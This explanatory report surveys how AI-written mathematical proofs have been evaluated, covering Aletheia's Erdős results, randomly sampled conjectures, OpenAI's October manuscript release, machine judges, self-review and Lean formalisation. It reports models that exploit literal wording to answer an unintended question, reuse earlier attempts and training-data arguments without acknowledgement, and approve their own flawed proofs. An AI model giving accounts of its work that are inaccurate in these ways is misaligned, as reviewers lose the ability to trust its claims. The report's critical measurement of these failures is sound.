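In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) published unusually complete figures on AI answers to open problems. In December 2025 they ran Google DeepMind's Aletheia on the 700 problems then marked open in Bloom's database, two months before the system attempted First Proof's first batch. Aletheia's AI checker marked 212 answers as potentially correct, and people read only those.

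Most of the first readers were not specialists in the problems' fields. They quickly cut the list to 27, accepting that this would make their judgements less reliable. Specialists then examined the 27 carefully and asked outside experts about novelty. The team gave 200 of the 212 answers a definite grade:

| Grade | Answers | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct as literally stated, but missing the intended question | 50 | 25% |
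| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

The other 12 were ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended.

The error rate is therefore 68.5% if a literal answer counts as correct and 93.5% if it doesn't. Both figures cover only answers that had passed an AI checker. Nobody graded the 488 answers it rejected, some of which may have been correct.

Even experts with plenty of time didn't always agree. Five mathematicians graded the original answer to problem 1051, and four accepted it. The fifth objected to an important deduction that Aletheia had justified only with the words "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences imply". The five still disagreed after a debate, so the team used an answer from another run instead, and that answer is counted among the 13 successes.

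Only four of the 13 answers were new. In five cases Aletheia found a published solution, and in another four it produced its own proof but people later found an earlier one. Of the four new answers, two solved only one part of a multi-part problem, and one followed immediately from published results. The experts thought none of the four would make a research paper by itself, although the solution to problem 1051 led to a more general result that did.

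The hardest work for the experts was searching the literature. The count of new solutions was once nine, and every later reduction came from questions about earlier work rather than from a mathematical error. The answer to problem 1089 was in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have known that they had solved an Erdős problem. Problem 397 turned out to be a variant of a question from the 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) contrasts problem 397 with problem 728, which was open but minor and was solved with known methods.

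Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems Aletheia resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", where a model reproduces an argument from its training data without crediting it. They read Aletheia's logs and found no sign that it had copied the earlier solutions directly, but the logs can't show what it had learned in training.

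### A correct answer to the wrong question

Aletheia often misread a question because a technical term in it had more than one accepted meaning. The team hadn't given it the conventions on Bloom's website, so some of these failures were partly due to the test setup.

Problem 75 went wrong for a different reason. It is about colouring the points of an infinite network so that linked points always have different colours. A finite network that needs few colours must have a large independent set, meaning a group of points with no links between them, because the points of the most common colour form one. A strengthened version of the problem asks whether the converse can fail for infinite networks. It asks if some network needs ℵ₁ colours, where ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable infinity, even though every finite piece of it has an independent set containing at least a fixed fraction of the piece's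 points.

Aletheia answered yes, with a network built from a very large ordered set D. The points are the pairs (x, y) of elements of D with x before y, and each pair (x, y) is linked to every pair (y, z).

We can find a large independent set in a finite piece by tossing a fair coin for each element of D that appears in it and keeping the pairs whose first element came up heads and whose second came up tails. No two of these pairs are linked, because the shared element y would have to be both tails and heads. Each pair has a 1/4 chance of being kept, so on average a quarter of the pairs are kept, and at least one outcome of the tosses must keep a quarter or more.

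If D is the right size, the whole network still needs ℵ₁ colours, but D then has to be so large that the network has more than ℵ₁ points. After consulting outside experts, the team learned that the problem was supposed to require a network with exactly ℵ₁ points. Bloom's website had copied the question accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős, who had left out this condition.

Aletheia's answer also had an invalid step, which the team fixed by assuming the continuum hypothesis. Aletheia did not cite a 1982 paper by Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi that already contained essentially the same result. A judge who checked only the argument would have found the invalid step but missed the more serious problem with the question.

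### Conjectures chosen at random

Erdős's problems are an unusual collection, and the problems that companies announce are even less typical. For *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, researchers instead collected conjectures from mathematics papers posted online since February 2026. AI models filtered out conjectures that were already settled or mentioned only as background, leaving 1,924. The researchers then picked 200 papers at random and one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures would not count more than others.

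Three OpenAI models attempted the conjectures in turn. GPT-5.6 Sol went first, with the full paper and web search. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro then tried the conjectures that were still unresolved, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried what was left after that. The later models also received the earlier attempts.

| Pass | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples | Proofs | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 49 | 33 | 118 |
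| Second | 118 | 15 | 11 | 92 |
| Third | 92 | 6 | 11 | 75 |
| Total | 200 | 70 | 55 | 75 |

Running the models cost a median of between $0.41 and $1.71 per conjecture for each pass. The first pass's instructions described an honest "unresolved" as far better than a proof with a gap, and the models left 75 of the 200 conjectures unresolved.

Nobody knows the error rate of the 125 proposed solutions, because no specialists graded them. An AI reviewer accepted 84%, and the researchers checked its verdicts only for obvious problems. Although they were not specialists, they still found answers that probably missed what the question intended. One gave a network with a single point as a counterexample, and another gave the trivial group, which has only one element. Some answers noted that the counterexample refuted the conjecture "exactly as stated", and many of these notes also suggested an amendment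 to the conjecture that would avoid the counterexample.

The novelty of the proofs was again in question, because a surprising number of the conjectures had been settled in a revised version of the original paper or in a later paper by other people. Nine of the proofs concerned conjectures that a later paper had settled, although three of those nine included an independent argument.

Partial progress was especially hard to judge. Longer unresolved attempts were no more likely than shorter ones to lead to a solution in the next pass. A reader could easily think that a solution was close because the unresolved attempts contained many intermediate results with proofs (a median of eight in the third pass). According to one third-pass answer, the main inequality in the previous attempt was false.

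### What happened to the citations

The researchers asked for precise references in the first pass because First Proof's second batch had so many missing citations. The median answer cited two works or named results besides the paper containing the conjecture. Unresolved attempts had the most citations, and counterexamples were the most likely to have none.

Given this request, GPT-5.6 Sol made a median of 18 web searches per conjecture, and some of its answers seemed to focus more on reviewing the literature than on solving the problem. The researchers therefore turned off web search for the later passes and told the models not to discuss whether the conjecture was already settled.

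The median stayed at two citations. In the first pass, more than half of the citations were to preprints, journal articles or other papers. In the later passes, about 60% only named a theorem or other result, and most of the rest were constructions and formulas. A named result is harder to check than a paper because the judge has to find a source and work out which version of the theorem the answer needs. Seven of the 11 third-pass proofs also built on the earlier attempts without acknowledging them.

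These figures show only how often the models cited something. Nobody systematically checked the sources against the claims, so the figures can't be compared with First Proof's counts of incorrect references.

### Why random sampling matters

Suppose an AI system can solve one open problem in fifty. Its developer runs it on 500 problems, it solves ten, and the developer publishes only those ten proofs. Someone who sees only the published proofs can't distinguish this system from one that solved every problem it was given.

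A random sample avoids this because the researchers choose the problems before they know the results, and then report all of them. The models offered a solution to 125 of the 200 conjectures, or 62.5%. The 95% interval for the share of all such conjectures they would attempt is about 56% to 69%. If specialists graded the 125 answers, the same calculation would give an interval for the share the models actually settle.

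The sample represents conjectures in recent papers, not famous open problems. Authors sometimes state a conjecture that they expect someone to settle soon, or that nobody has seriously tried to prove. An AI reviewer judged that about 60% of the counterexamples in the first two passes would be on a specialist's standard list of things to try. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the models would do on problems that experts have failed to solve for decades.

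### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 groups of results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

These problems were far more important than the ones Aletheia had solved. One proof shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich as saying that a human would have won "an instant Fields Medal" for the proof.

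Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. There was a complete Lean proof for 42%, which rules out a false step but doesn't show that the formal statement matches the intended one.

OpenAI made the first corrections within a day, when it withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. OpenAI keeps a public log of the changes.

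Together, the withdrawals and repairs affected 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. This is a lower limit on the share with errors, because readers had only four days to look for them. The mathematician Henry Wilton, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), expected checking and digesting the proofs to take months, and said the write-ups seemed to "vary wildly in quality".

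Most of the remaining risk is in the roughly 216 groups of results without a Lean proof, some of which OpenAI warned "could have issues". If a tenth of these groups contained a serious error, that would be about 22 groups, or 6% of the release. An error in one paper could also affect others that rely on it, as the sign error did. For example, the 62-page paper on whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions relies on two other new papers from the same release.

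Wilton also complained that OpenAI hadn't explained how it selected the problems or how often its attempts failed. The 372 published groups are about 9% of the 4,000 problems posed, and the fully solved ones are about 6%. These figures don't show how many of the other 3,600 or so attempts produced a wrong proof and how many produced no proof.

Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. Readers cannot tell whether the later list was harder without knowing how OpenAI chose the problems each time. Only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

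### How computer scientists approached the proofs

The release included 73 papers on theoretical computer science. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, sorts them into 40 groups and marks the ones with a Lean proof. Experts could use it to decide which papers to read first and which most needed checking.

The best-known result is a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof is formalised in Lean, so experts didn't have to read it to find out whether the conjecture was true, but they still wanted to know why. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for years,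 found much of the paper unclear and full of name-dropping. Moshkovitz felt it was like the work of "someone who’s on psychedelics".

Later that month, models from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. Both companies produced Lean proofs, but Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covered a weaker theorem than the one the company announced, so experts have to check the rest of the argument by reading it.

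OpenAI recruited three academics, without pay or a confidentiality agreement, to run a human review. According to Novaknown, this was the only organised one, and a month after the announcement no human had confirmed the result. First Proof's referees had reviewed a whole batch in only two days, but the answers were short and the referees had human solutions to compare them with.

### How the denominator changes the error rate

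The same set of results can have very different error rates, depending on which answers or problems go into the denominator.

| Counted as a success | Out of | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Aletheia: 13 answers to the intended question | 700 problems posed | 98% |
| Aletheia: the same 13 answers | 200 graded answers | 93.5% |
| Aletheia: 63 answers correct as literally stated | 200 graded answers | 68.5% |
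| Random conjectures: 105 answers an AI reviewer accepted | 200 conjectures posed | 47.5% |
| Random conjectures: the same 105 answers | 125 answers offered | 16% |
| OpenAI: 372 published groups of results | about 4,000 problems posed | about 91% |
| OpenAI: 719 papers not withdrawn by 10 October | 722 papers published | 0.4% |

The rates per problem posed and per answer offered differ because many problems ended without an answer, as also happened with Siege in First Proof's third batch. A third rate, calculated from published papers, is useful to people who read only those papers, but it depends as much on how carefully the publisher checks them as on how good the model is.

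A publisher can get the last rate close to zero by releasing only results that a computer has checked. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* records that OpenAI released results on ten open problems in August 2026, all with Lean proofs. The error rate among these released results would be the same even if the model had failed on a thousand other problems.

The number of answers experts have to read also matters, because their time is scarce. In the Aletheia study, people graded about 15 answers for every one that correctly addressed the intended question, and 50 for every new result. Feng and colleagues followed Terence Tao's advice to emphasise their failure figures. They note that people who argue AI speeds up mathematics tend to leave out the time experts spend finding errors and searching for earlier solutions.

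## Machine judges and formal proofs measured against experts

AI systems can write proofs far faster than specialists can read them. Grading took about one and a third working days per answer in First Proof's third batch. At that rate, one expert would need 2,000 working days, or about eight years, to grade five systems' answers to 300 questions. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* cites the mathematician Henry Cohn's warning that people who produce AI solutions without checking them shift the checking onto other researchers.

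There are two main ways to save experts' time. One is to use a machine judge, an AI model that reads a proof in ordinary mathematical prose and decides whether it is correct. The other is to translate the proof into Lean, so that a computer checks every step.

### How to test a machine judge

Experts label a set of proofs as correct or incorrect. The machine judge then labels the same proofs, and researchers count two kinds of mistake. The false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect proofs that the judge accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct proofs that it rejects. These rates may be very different, which overall accuracy doesn't show. If 90% of the proofs in a set are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate but has a false acceptance rate of 100%.

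The Open Proof Corpus, a large collection of AI-written proofs that Dekoninck and colleagues published in 2025, was an early source of such labels. *QEDBENCH* cites it among several studies of olympiad proofs that found AI judges often overrate proofs and reward superficial plausibility. Later researchers have used the corpus to train and test AI judges.

Experts' labels can also be wrong. *One-Sided Verification* used a set of 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, which PhD-level mathematicians had labelled step by step. The researchers re-examined the 42 solutions labelled correct and found that five were incorrect.

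One of these five was about a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The solution claimed that every cut must run all the way across the large rectangle. This is false. If you cut a square in half horizontally and then cut only the lower half vertically, the vertical cut stops in the middle of the square, where only the two lower pieces have a corner. A machine judge that rejected this solution would have lost a mark under the original labels.

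### TCS-Bench: 300 theorems and one machine judge

*TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) used a machine judge to grade proofs in theoretical computer science. Its 300 tasks come from papers accepted at three leading conferences between 2020 and 2026. Each task gives a model the necessary definitions, some earlier results and a statement to prove, but not the published proof.

A task's difficulty depends on which earlier results it includes. Suppose a theorem follows from lemma C, which follows from lemmas A and B. A model given all three lemmas only has to put them together, but a model given only A and B has to find and prove C itself.

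The judge receives everything the model received, plus the published proof. It makes four calls to Gemini 3.1 Flash, a cheap model, and accepts an answer if at least three of the calls do. Requiring three acceptances filters out chance mistakes, but it helps little if all four calls tend to miss the same error.

To measure the judge's accuracy, Paparas and colleagues had experts review AI proofs from other tasks and assemble 50 correct and 50 incorrect ones. The judge agreed with the experts on over 90% of them.

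This figure is probably too high, because the team seems to have tuned the judge on the same 100 proofs used to test it. Paparas and colleagues ran a program on these proofs that automatically improves prompts, and the prompt it produced is the one that scored over 90%. They call the proofs a held-out set, and the proofs are separate from the 300 benchmark tasks, but the paper describes no second set of labelled proofs. Even without this problem, 90 correct verdicts out of 100 would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 83% to 94%.

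The scores are therefore the share of proofs that a machine judge accepted, and estimating the true success rates requires knowing which mistakes the judge makes. The table shows the estimated success rates under three assumptions about those mistakes, if the judge's accuracy on the balanced set of 100 proofs were exactly 90%.

| System | Accepted by the judge | True rate if it errs on 10% of both kinds of proof | True rate if it only errs by accepting (20% of incorrect proofs) | True rate if it only errs by rejecting (20% of correct proofs) |
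|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colosseum (Google's harness) | 71% | 76% | 64% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Pro | 68% | 73% | 60% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 DeepThink | 52% | 53% | 40% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 28% | 16% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 25% | 13% | 38% |

GPT-5.6 Pro scored 68%, but its true success rate could thus be anywhere from 60% to 85%. The ranking is the same in every column only because the calculation assumes that the judge is equally reliable for every system.

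Another cause of Opus 5's low score is that it ran out of tokens before answering 162 of the 300 tasks. The judge accepted about 98 (71%) of its 138 answers, although the tasks Opus 5 finished were probably easier than the rest.

These scores are also hard to compare with First Proof's. The published proofs may have been in the models' training data, and the tasks supply useful lemmas. But the models are told that any error in arithmetic or in the direction of an inequality invalidates a proof, while a First Proof referee could pass an answer containing such an error with minor revisions.

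### Why 90% accuracy can mean mostly wrong acceptances

A user of a machine judge usually wants to know how likely an accepted proof is to be correct. That depends on how many of the submitted proofs were correct.

Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on both correct and incorrect proofs, and 300 of 1,000 proofs are correct. It accepts 270 of the correct proofs and 70 of the 700 incorrect ones. Of the 340 it accepts, 79% are correct.

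Now suppose that only 50 of the 1,000 proofs are correct, as might happen with hard open problems. The same judge accepts 45 correct proofs and 95 incorrect ones, so only 32% of the proofs it accepts are correct.

In general, if a share s of the proofs are correct, and the judge accepts a share a of the incorrect ones and rejects a share b of the correct ones, the share of its acceptances that are correct is

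s(1 − b) / [s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a].

When correct proofs are rare, the false acceptance rate matters most. In the second example, lowering it from 10% to 1% would raise the share of accepted proofs that are correct from 32% to 83%. Eliminating false rejections instead would raise that share only to 34%.

This effect may have occurred in Google DeepMind's search through Erdős's problems, since most of the answers its AI checker accepted were wrong.

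### Where machine and human verdicts part

The largest comparison of machine and human verdicts, *QEDBENCH*, uses university-level problems. In it, 48 people with doctoral-level training spent over 1,000 hours grading more than 1,300 AI proofs, and seven AI models graded the same proofs. A score of at least 0.9 out of 1 counted as a pass. The table gives the results for three of the models. The last column's figures for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick are calculated from the other numbers.

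| Judge | Proofs passed | Passed, of those the experts failed | Failed, of those the experts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was the closest to the experts', partly because its wrong passes and wrong failures offset each other. It passed about 40% of the proofs that the experts failed, and failed about 12% of those they passed. A similar pass rate is therefore weak evidence that a machine judge can replace an expert.

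GPT-5.2 Pro had the lowest false acceptance rate of the seven judges, at 38%, but that would be far too high for open problems. If only 5% of the proofs were correct, about 11% of the ones it accepted would be correct. All seven judges are older than the best models of late 2026, which may do better.

Whether the machine judges scored too high or too low varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick gave scores that averaged 0.36 higher than the experts'. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 gave scores about 0.15 lower, probably because the experts accepted routine steps that an answer had left out. A comparison between two AI systems could therefore be unfair if one answers more combinatorics questions than the other.

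More detailed instructions made little difference. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the experts' scores when it used a general marking scheme, and 0.67 when it used one written for a specific course. The experts used only the general scheme, so the second comparison is less direct.

In *GTBench*, Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026) looked at a smaller set of proofs, five models' answers to 11 graduate-level graph theory problems. Three people with experience grading graduate mathematics marked every answer, as did GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model. All four had a reference proof.

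GPT-4o passed 82% of the answers from GPT-5, the strongest model, and the human graders passed 81%. The gap was wider for the weaker models. GPT-4o passed 27% of Mistral Large 3's answers, compared with the human average of 12%, and 36% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's, compared with 21%.

When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, Gemini's answers grew from an average of about 4,000 words to 7,600. GPT-4o then passed none of them, while the human graders passed 18%. Nader and colleagues blame the length, which also made it hard for people to find the main argument. With only 11 problems, each answer changes a model's score by nine percentage points, so these gaps are a few answers each.

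Even when GPT-4o rejected an answer, its reason could differ from the experts'. On a question about cycles with an even number of edges, two experts found that four of the models had invented or misstated a theorem. GPT-4o classified the same answers as using an unsuitable method. Someone using that diagnosis to repair a proof could waste time looking for a new method.

A lenient judge can still rank systems correctly. In *FORMALTCS*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an AI model, Qwen3.8-Max, score ordinary-language proofs of theorems from recent computer science papers. On a random sample, its scores averaged about 8% higher than the experts', but both ranked the eight tested models in the same order. TCS-Bench's ranking may likewise be more trustworthy than its percentages.

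### Models that check their own work

Paparas and colleagues found that asking a model which of its own drafts are correct works poorly, though it is the easiest way for a harness to check them. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, repeated reviews were unanimous in 93.4% of cases, so repeating the review seldom revealed any disagreement.

Their harness, Colosseum, therefore uses two Gemini models. Each produces a proof, and one model then reviews the other's proof eight times. If that proof passes at most four of the reviews, Colosseum submits the reviewing model's own proof instead. According to TCS-Bench's judge, Colosseum solved 162 tasks with one model alone and 165 with the other. With both models and the reviews, it solved 213 of the 217 tasks for which at least one of the two proofs was acceptable.

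This is a large gain, but the judge that awarded the marks was also a Gemini model. Some of the reviewer's success may come from applying the judge's standards or missing the same errors. Experts could measure this by grading a sample of the choices.

An audit of the harness Ansatz also suggests that self-review is too lenient. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes an experiment in which the AI agents that wrote intermediate results for First Proof's second batch also reviewed them. They rejected 3 of 831 submissions, or 0.4%. A fresh AI reviewer then examined 206 of the results they had accepted and rejected 20, or 10%.

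The 10% applies only to the accepted results that were audited. The audit covered every available record for four problems but only a selection, including the main claims, for the others. No expert checked the 20 rejections, so some of them may be mistaken. Still, one of them undermined the claimed solution to the heat-equation question, reducing the number of problems that this version of Ansatz had solved from seven to six.

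Even a low error rate matters when a proof uses many intermediate results. If a proof depends on 20 lemmas and each has an independent 1% chance of being false, there is an 18% chance that at least one is false. If each has a 10% chance, the figure is 88%.

For the 200 randomly sampled conjectures in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, a new instance of the model that had proposed a solution checked it, an arrangement somewhere between self-review and outside review. These reviewers accepted 80% to 85% of the proofs and counterexamples from the first two passes, and all 17 from the third.

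The perfect score is probably more than luck. If third-pass solutions had been accepted at the earlier rate, all 17 would have passed only about 3% of the time. The third pass used a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, both to write the solutions and to review them. The solutions may have been better, or the model may have missed its own errors during review. Only experts could tell which. The researchers warn against treating the acceptance rates as rates of newly solved problems.

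Self-review probably suffers less from favouritism than from models overlooking the same errors when checking a proof that they overlooked when writing it. QEDBENCH tested whether judges gave higher scores to models from their own company, after allowing for proof quality, and found differences of at most 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Filtering proofs before experts read them

A machine judge can save time even when experts have the final say. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, it discards incorrect proofs and experts read the rest. Most importantly, it must discard very few correct proofs, since those are rare and valuable.

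With the same symbols as before, the number of proofs that experts must read for each correct one they find is

1 + (1 − s)a / [s(1 − b)].

If 5% of the proofs are correct and nobody filters them, experts read 20 for each correct one. A judge that is right 90% of the time on both correct and incorrect proofs lowers this to about 3, but it also discards a tenth of the correct ones.

The paper's system, OSVerify, first uses an AI model to look for possible errors in the whole proof and then in smaller pieces of it. It then checks each suspected error 16 times, with the whole proof as context, and takes a vote on whether the error is real and serious enough to invalidate the argument. It rejects the proof if it confirms even one such error.

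The researchers tested OSVerify on 94 answers to the questions in First Proof's first two batches. People had judged 35 of the answers correct and 59 incorrect. The researchers used weak models as judges to imitate problems too hard for the judge to solve.

The next table shows the results for one of these models, gpt-oss-120b, when it could reject at most 5% of the correct answers. The last column applies the formula to a case where 5% of the proofs are correct.

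| Method | Incorrect answers rejected | Proofs experts read per correct one |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 20 |
| 16 votes on the whole proof | 36% | about 14 |
| OSVerify | 58% | about 9 |
| OSVerify with extra training | 62% | about 9 |

Looking for specific errors worked better than adding more votes on the whole proof. Raising the number of votes from 16 to 64 left the share of incorrect answers rejected at about 36%.

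These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the same 94 answers to choose the number of votes needed for rejection. The 5% limit also means that the judge could reject at most one of the 35 correct answers, so a single unusual proof could change the results.

The researchers avoided the first problem in a test on solutions to the undergraduate Putnam competition by setting the threshold on separate solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 incorrect solutions and 2 of 50 correct ones. They didn't repeat this check on research-level proofs.

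With stronger models, OSVerify has found errors that people and other AI reviewers had missed. It reported mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that the researchers gave it, and experts confirmed them. The preprints' main conclusions held after revisions. It also found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, after human review and 12 rounds of review by other AI models. These cases show that the system can help experts, but they don't show how many false alarms the experts had to dismiss.

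### What Lean settles

Lean removes the need for a person to follow the argument. If it accepts a complete proof, every step follows from the definitions and the permitted axioms. The file must not contain placeholders for missing steps or extra axioms that assume the result, but a program can check for both.

A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question. Suppose someone translates Goldbach's conjecture into Lean and mistakenly adds the condition "less than 2" to "greater than 2". No number satisfies both conditions, so the theorem is trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of it even though the proof establishes nothing about Goldbach's conjecture.

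Other mismatches are harder to see. A polygon with n corners has n(n − 3)/2 diagonals. Two points on a circle are neighbours, so they have no diagonal between them, but in ordinary arithmetic the formula gives −1. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0 and the formula correctly gives 0. A formula can therefore be provable in Lean for values where it fails in ordinary arithmetic. This case is harmless, but a similar difference in a research paper could change what a theorem means.

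Wang and colleagues give the best figures on how often translations go wrong. Five experts took a central theorem and its proof from each of 143 papers presented at leading computer science conferences in 2025 and 2026, and translated them into Lean with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The experts had to make substantive changes to 31% of the formal statements the AI drafted but only 15% of the formal proofs. This difference makes sense because Lean flags invalid steps in a proof, while an inaccurate statement can compile without warning.

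The experts also cross-checked one another's work, agreeing on 86% of the short summaries of what each theorem claims, 90% of the full statements in ordinary language and 93% of the formal proofs. Those proofs had already passed Lean's checks, so the disagreements were presumably about whether the formal version matched the paper. The five experts belonged to the research team and had trained on the same manual, so outside experts might have agreed less often.

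AI systems are worse at translating theorems into formal statements than at proving them. The best model, Claude Opus 5, produced an acceptable formal statement for 11% of the theorems when given each one in ordinary language and allowed eight attempts. It proved 29% when given the experts' formal statements.

The 11% may be too low. A translation counted as correct only if a program could prove in Lean that it was equivalent to the experts' version, and the program could fail to find a proof even when the two were equivalent. A machine judge might have accepted more translations, but it could also have accepted some that were subtly wrong.

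Many AI results come without a Lean proof. Ansatz's developers report results on 12 open problems, five of them with Lean proofs. The other seven rely on review by AI models, with some early comments from mathematicians. One of the seven is a claimed full solution to an Erdős problem about networks made of star shapes.

A Lean proof can greatly reduce how much an expert has to read. The proofs that Wang and colleagues collected average 1,888 lines, but someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true can skip nearly all of those lines and read only the formal statement and the definitions it uses. A mistranslated lemma inside the proof cannot make the final theorem false, because Lean has checked that the theorem follows from the lemma as formally stated. Anyone who wants to reuse the lemma elsewhere still has to check its statement.
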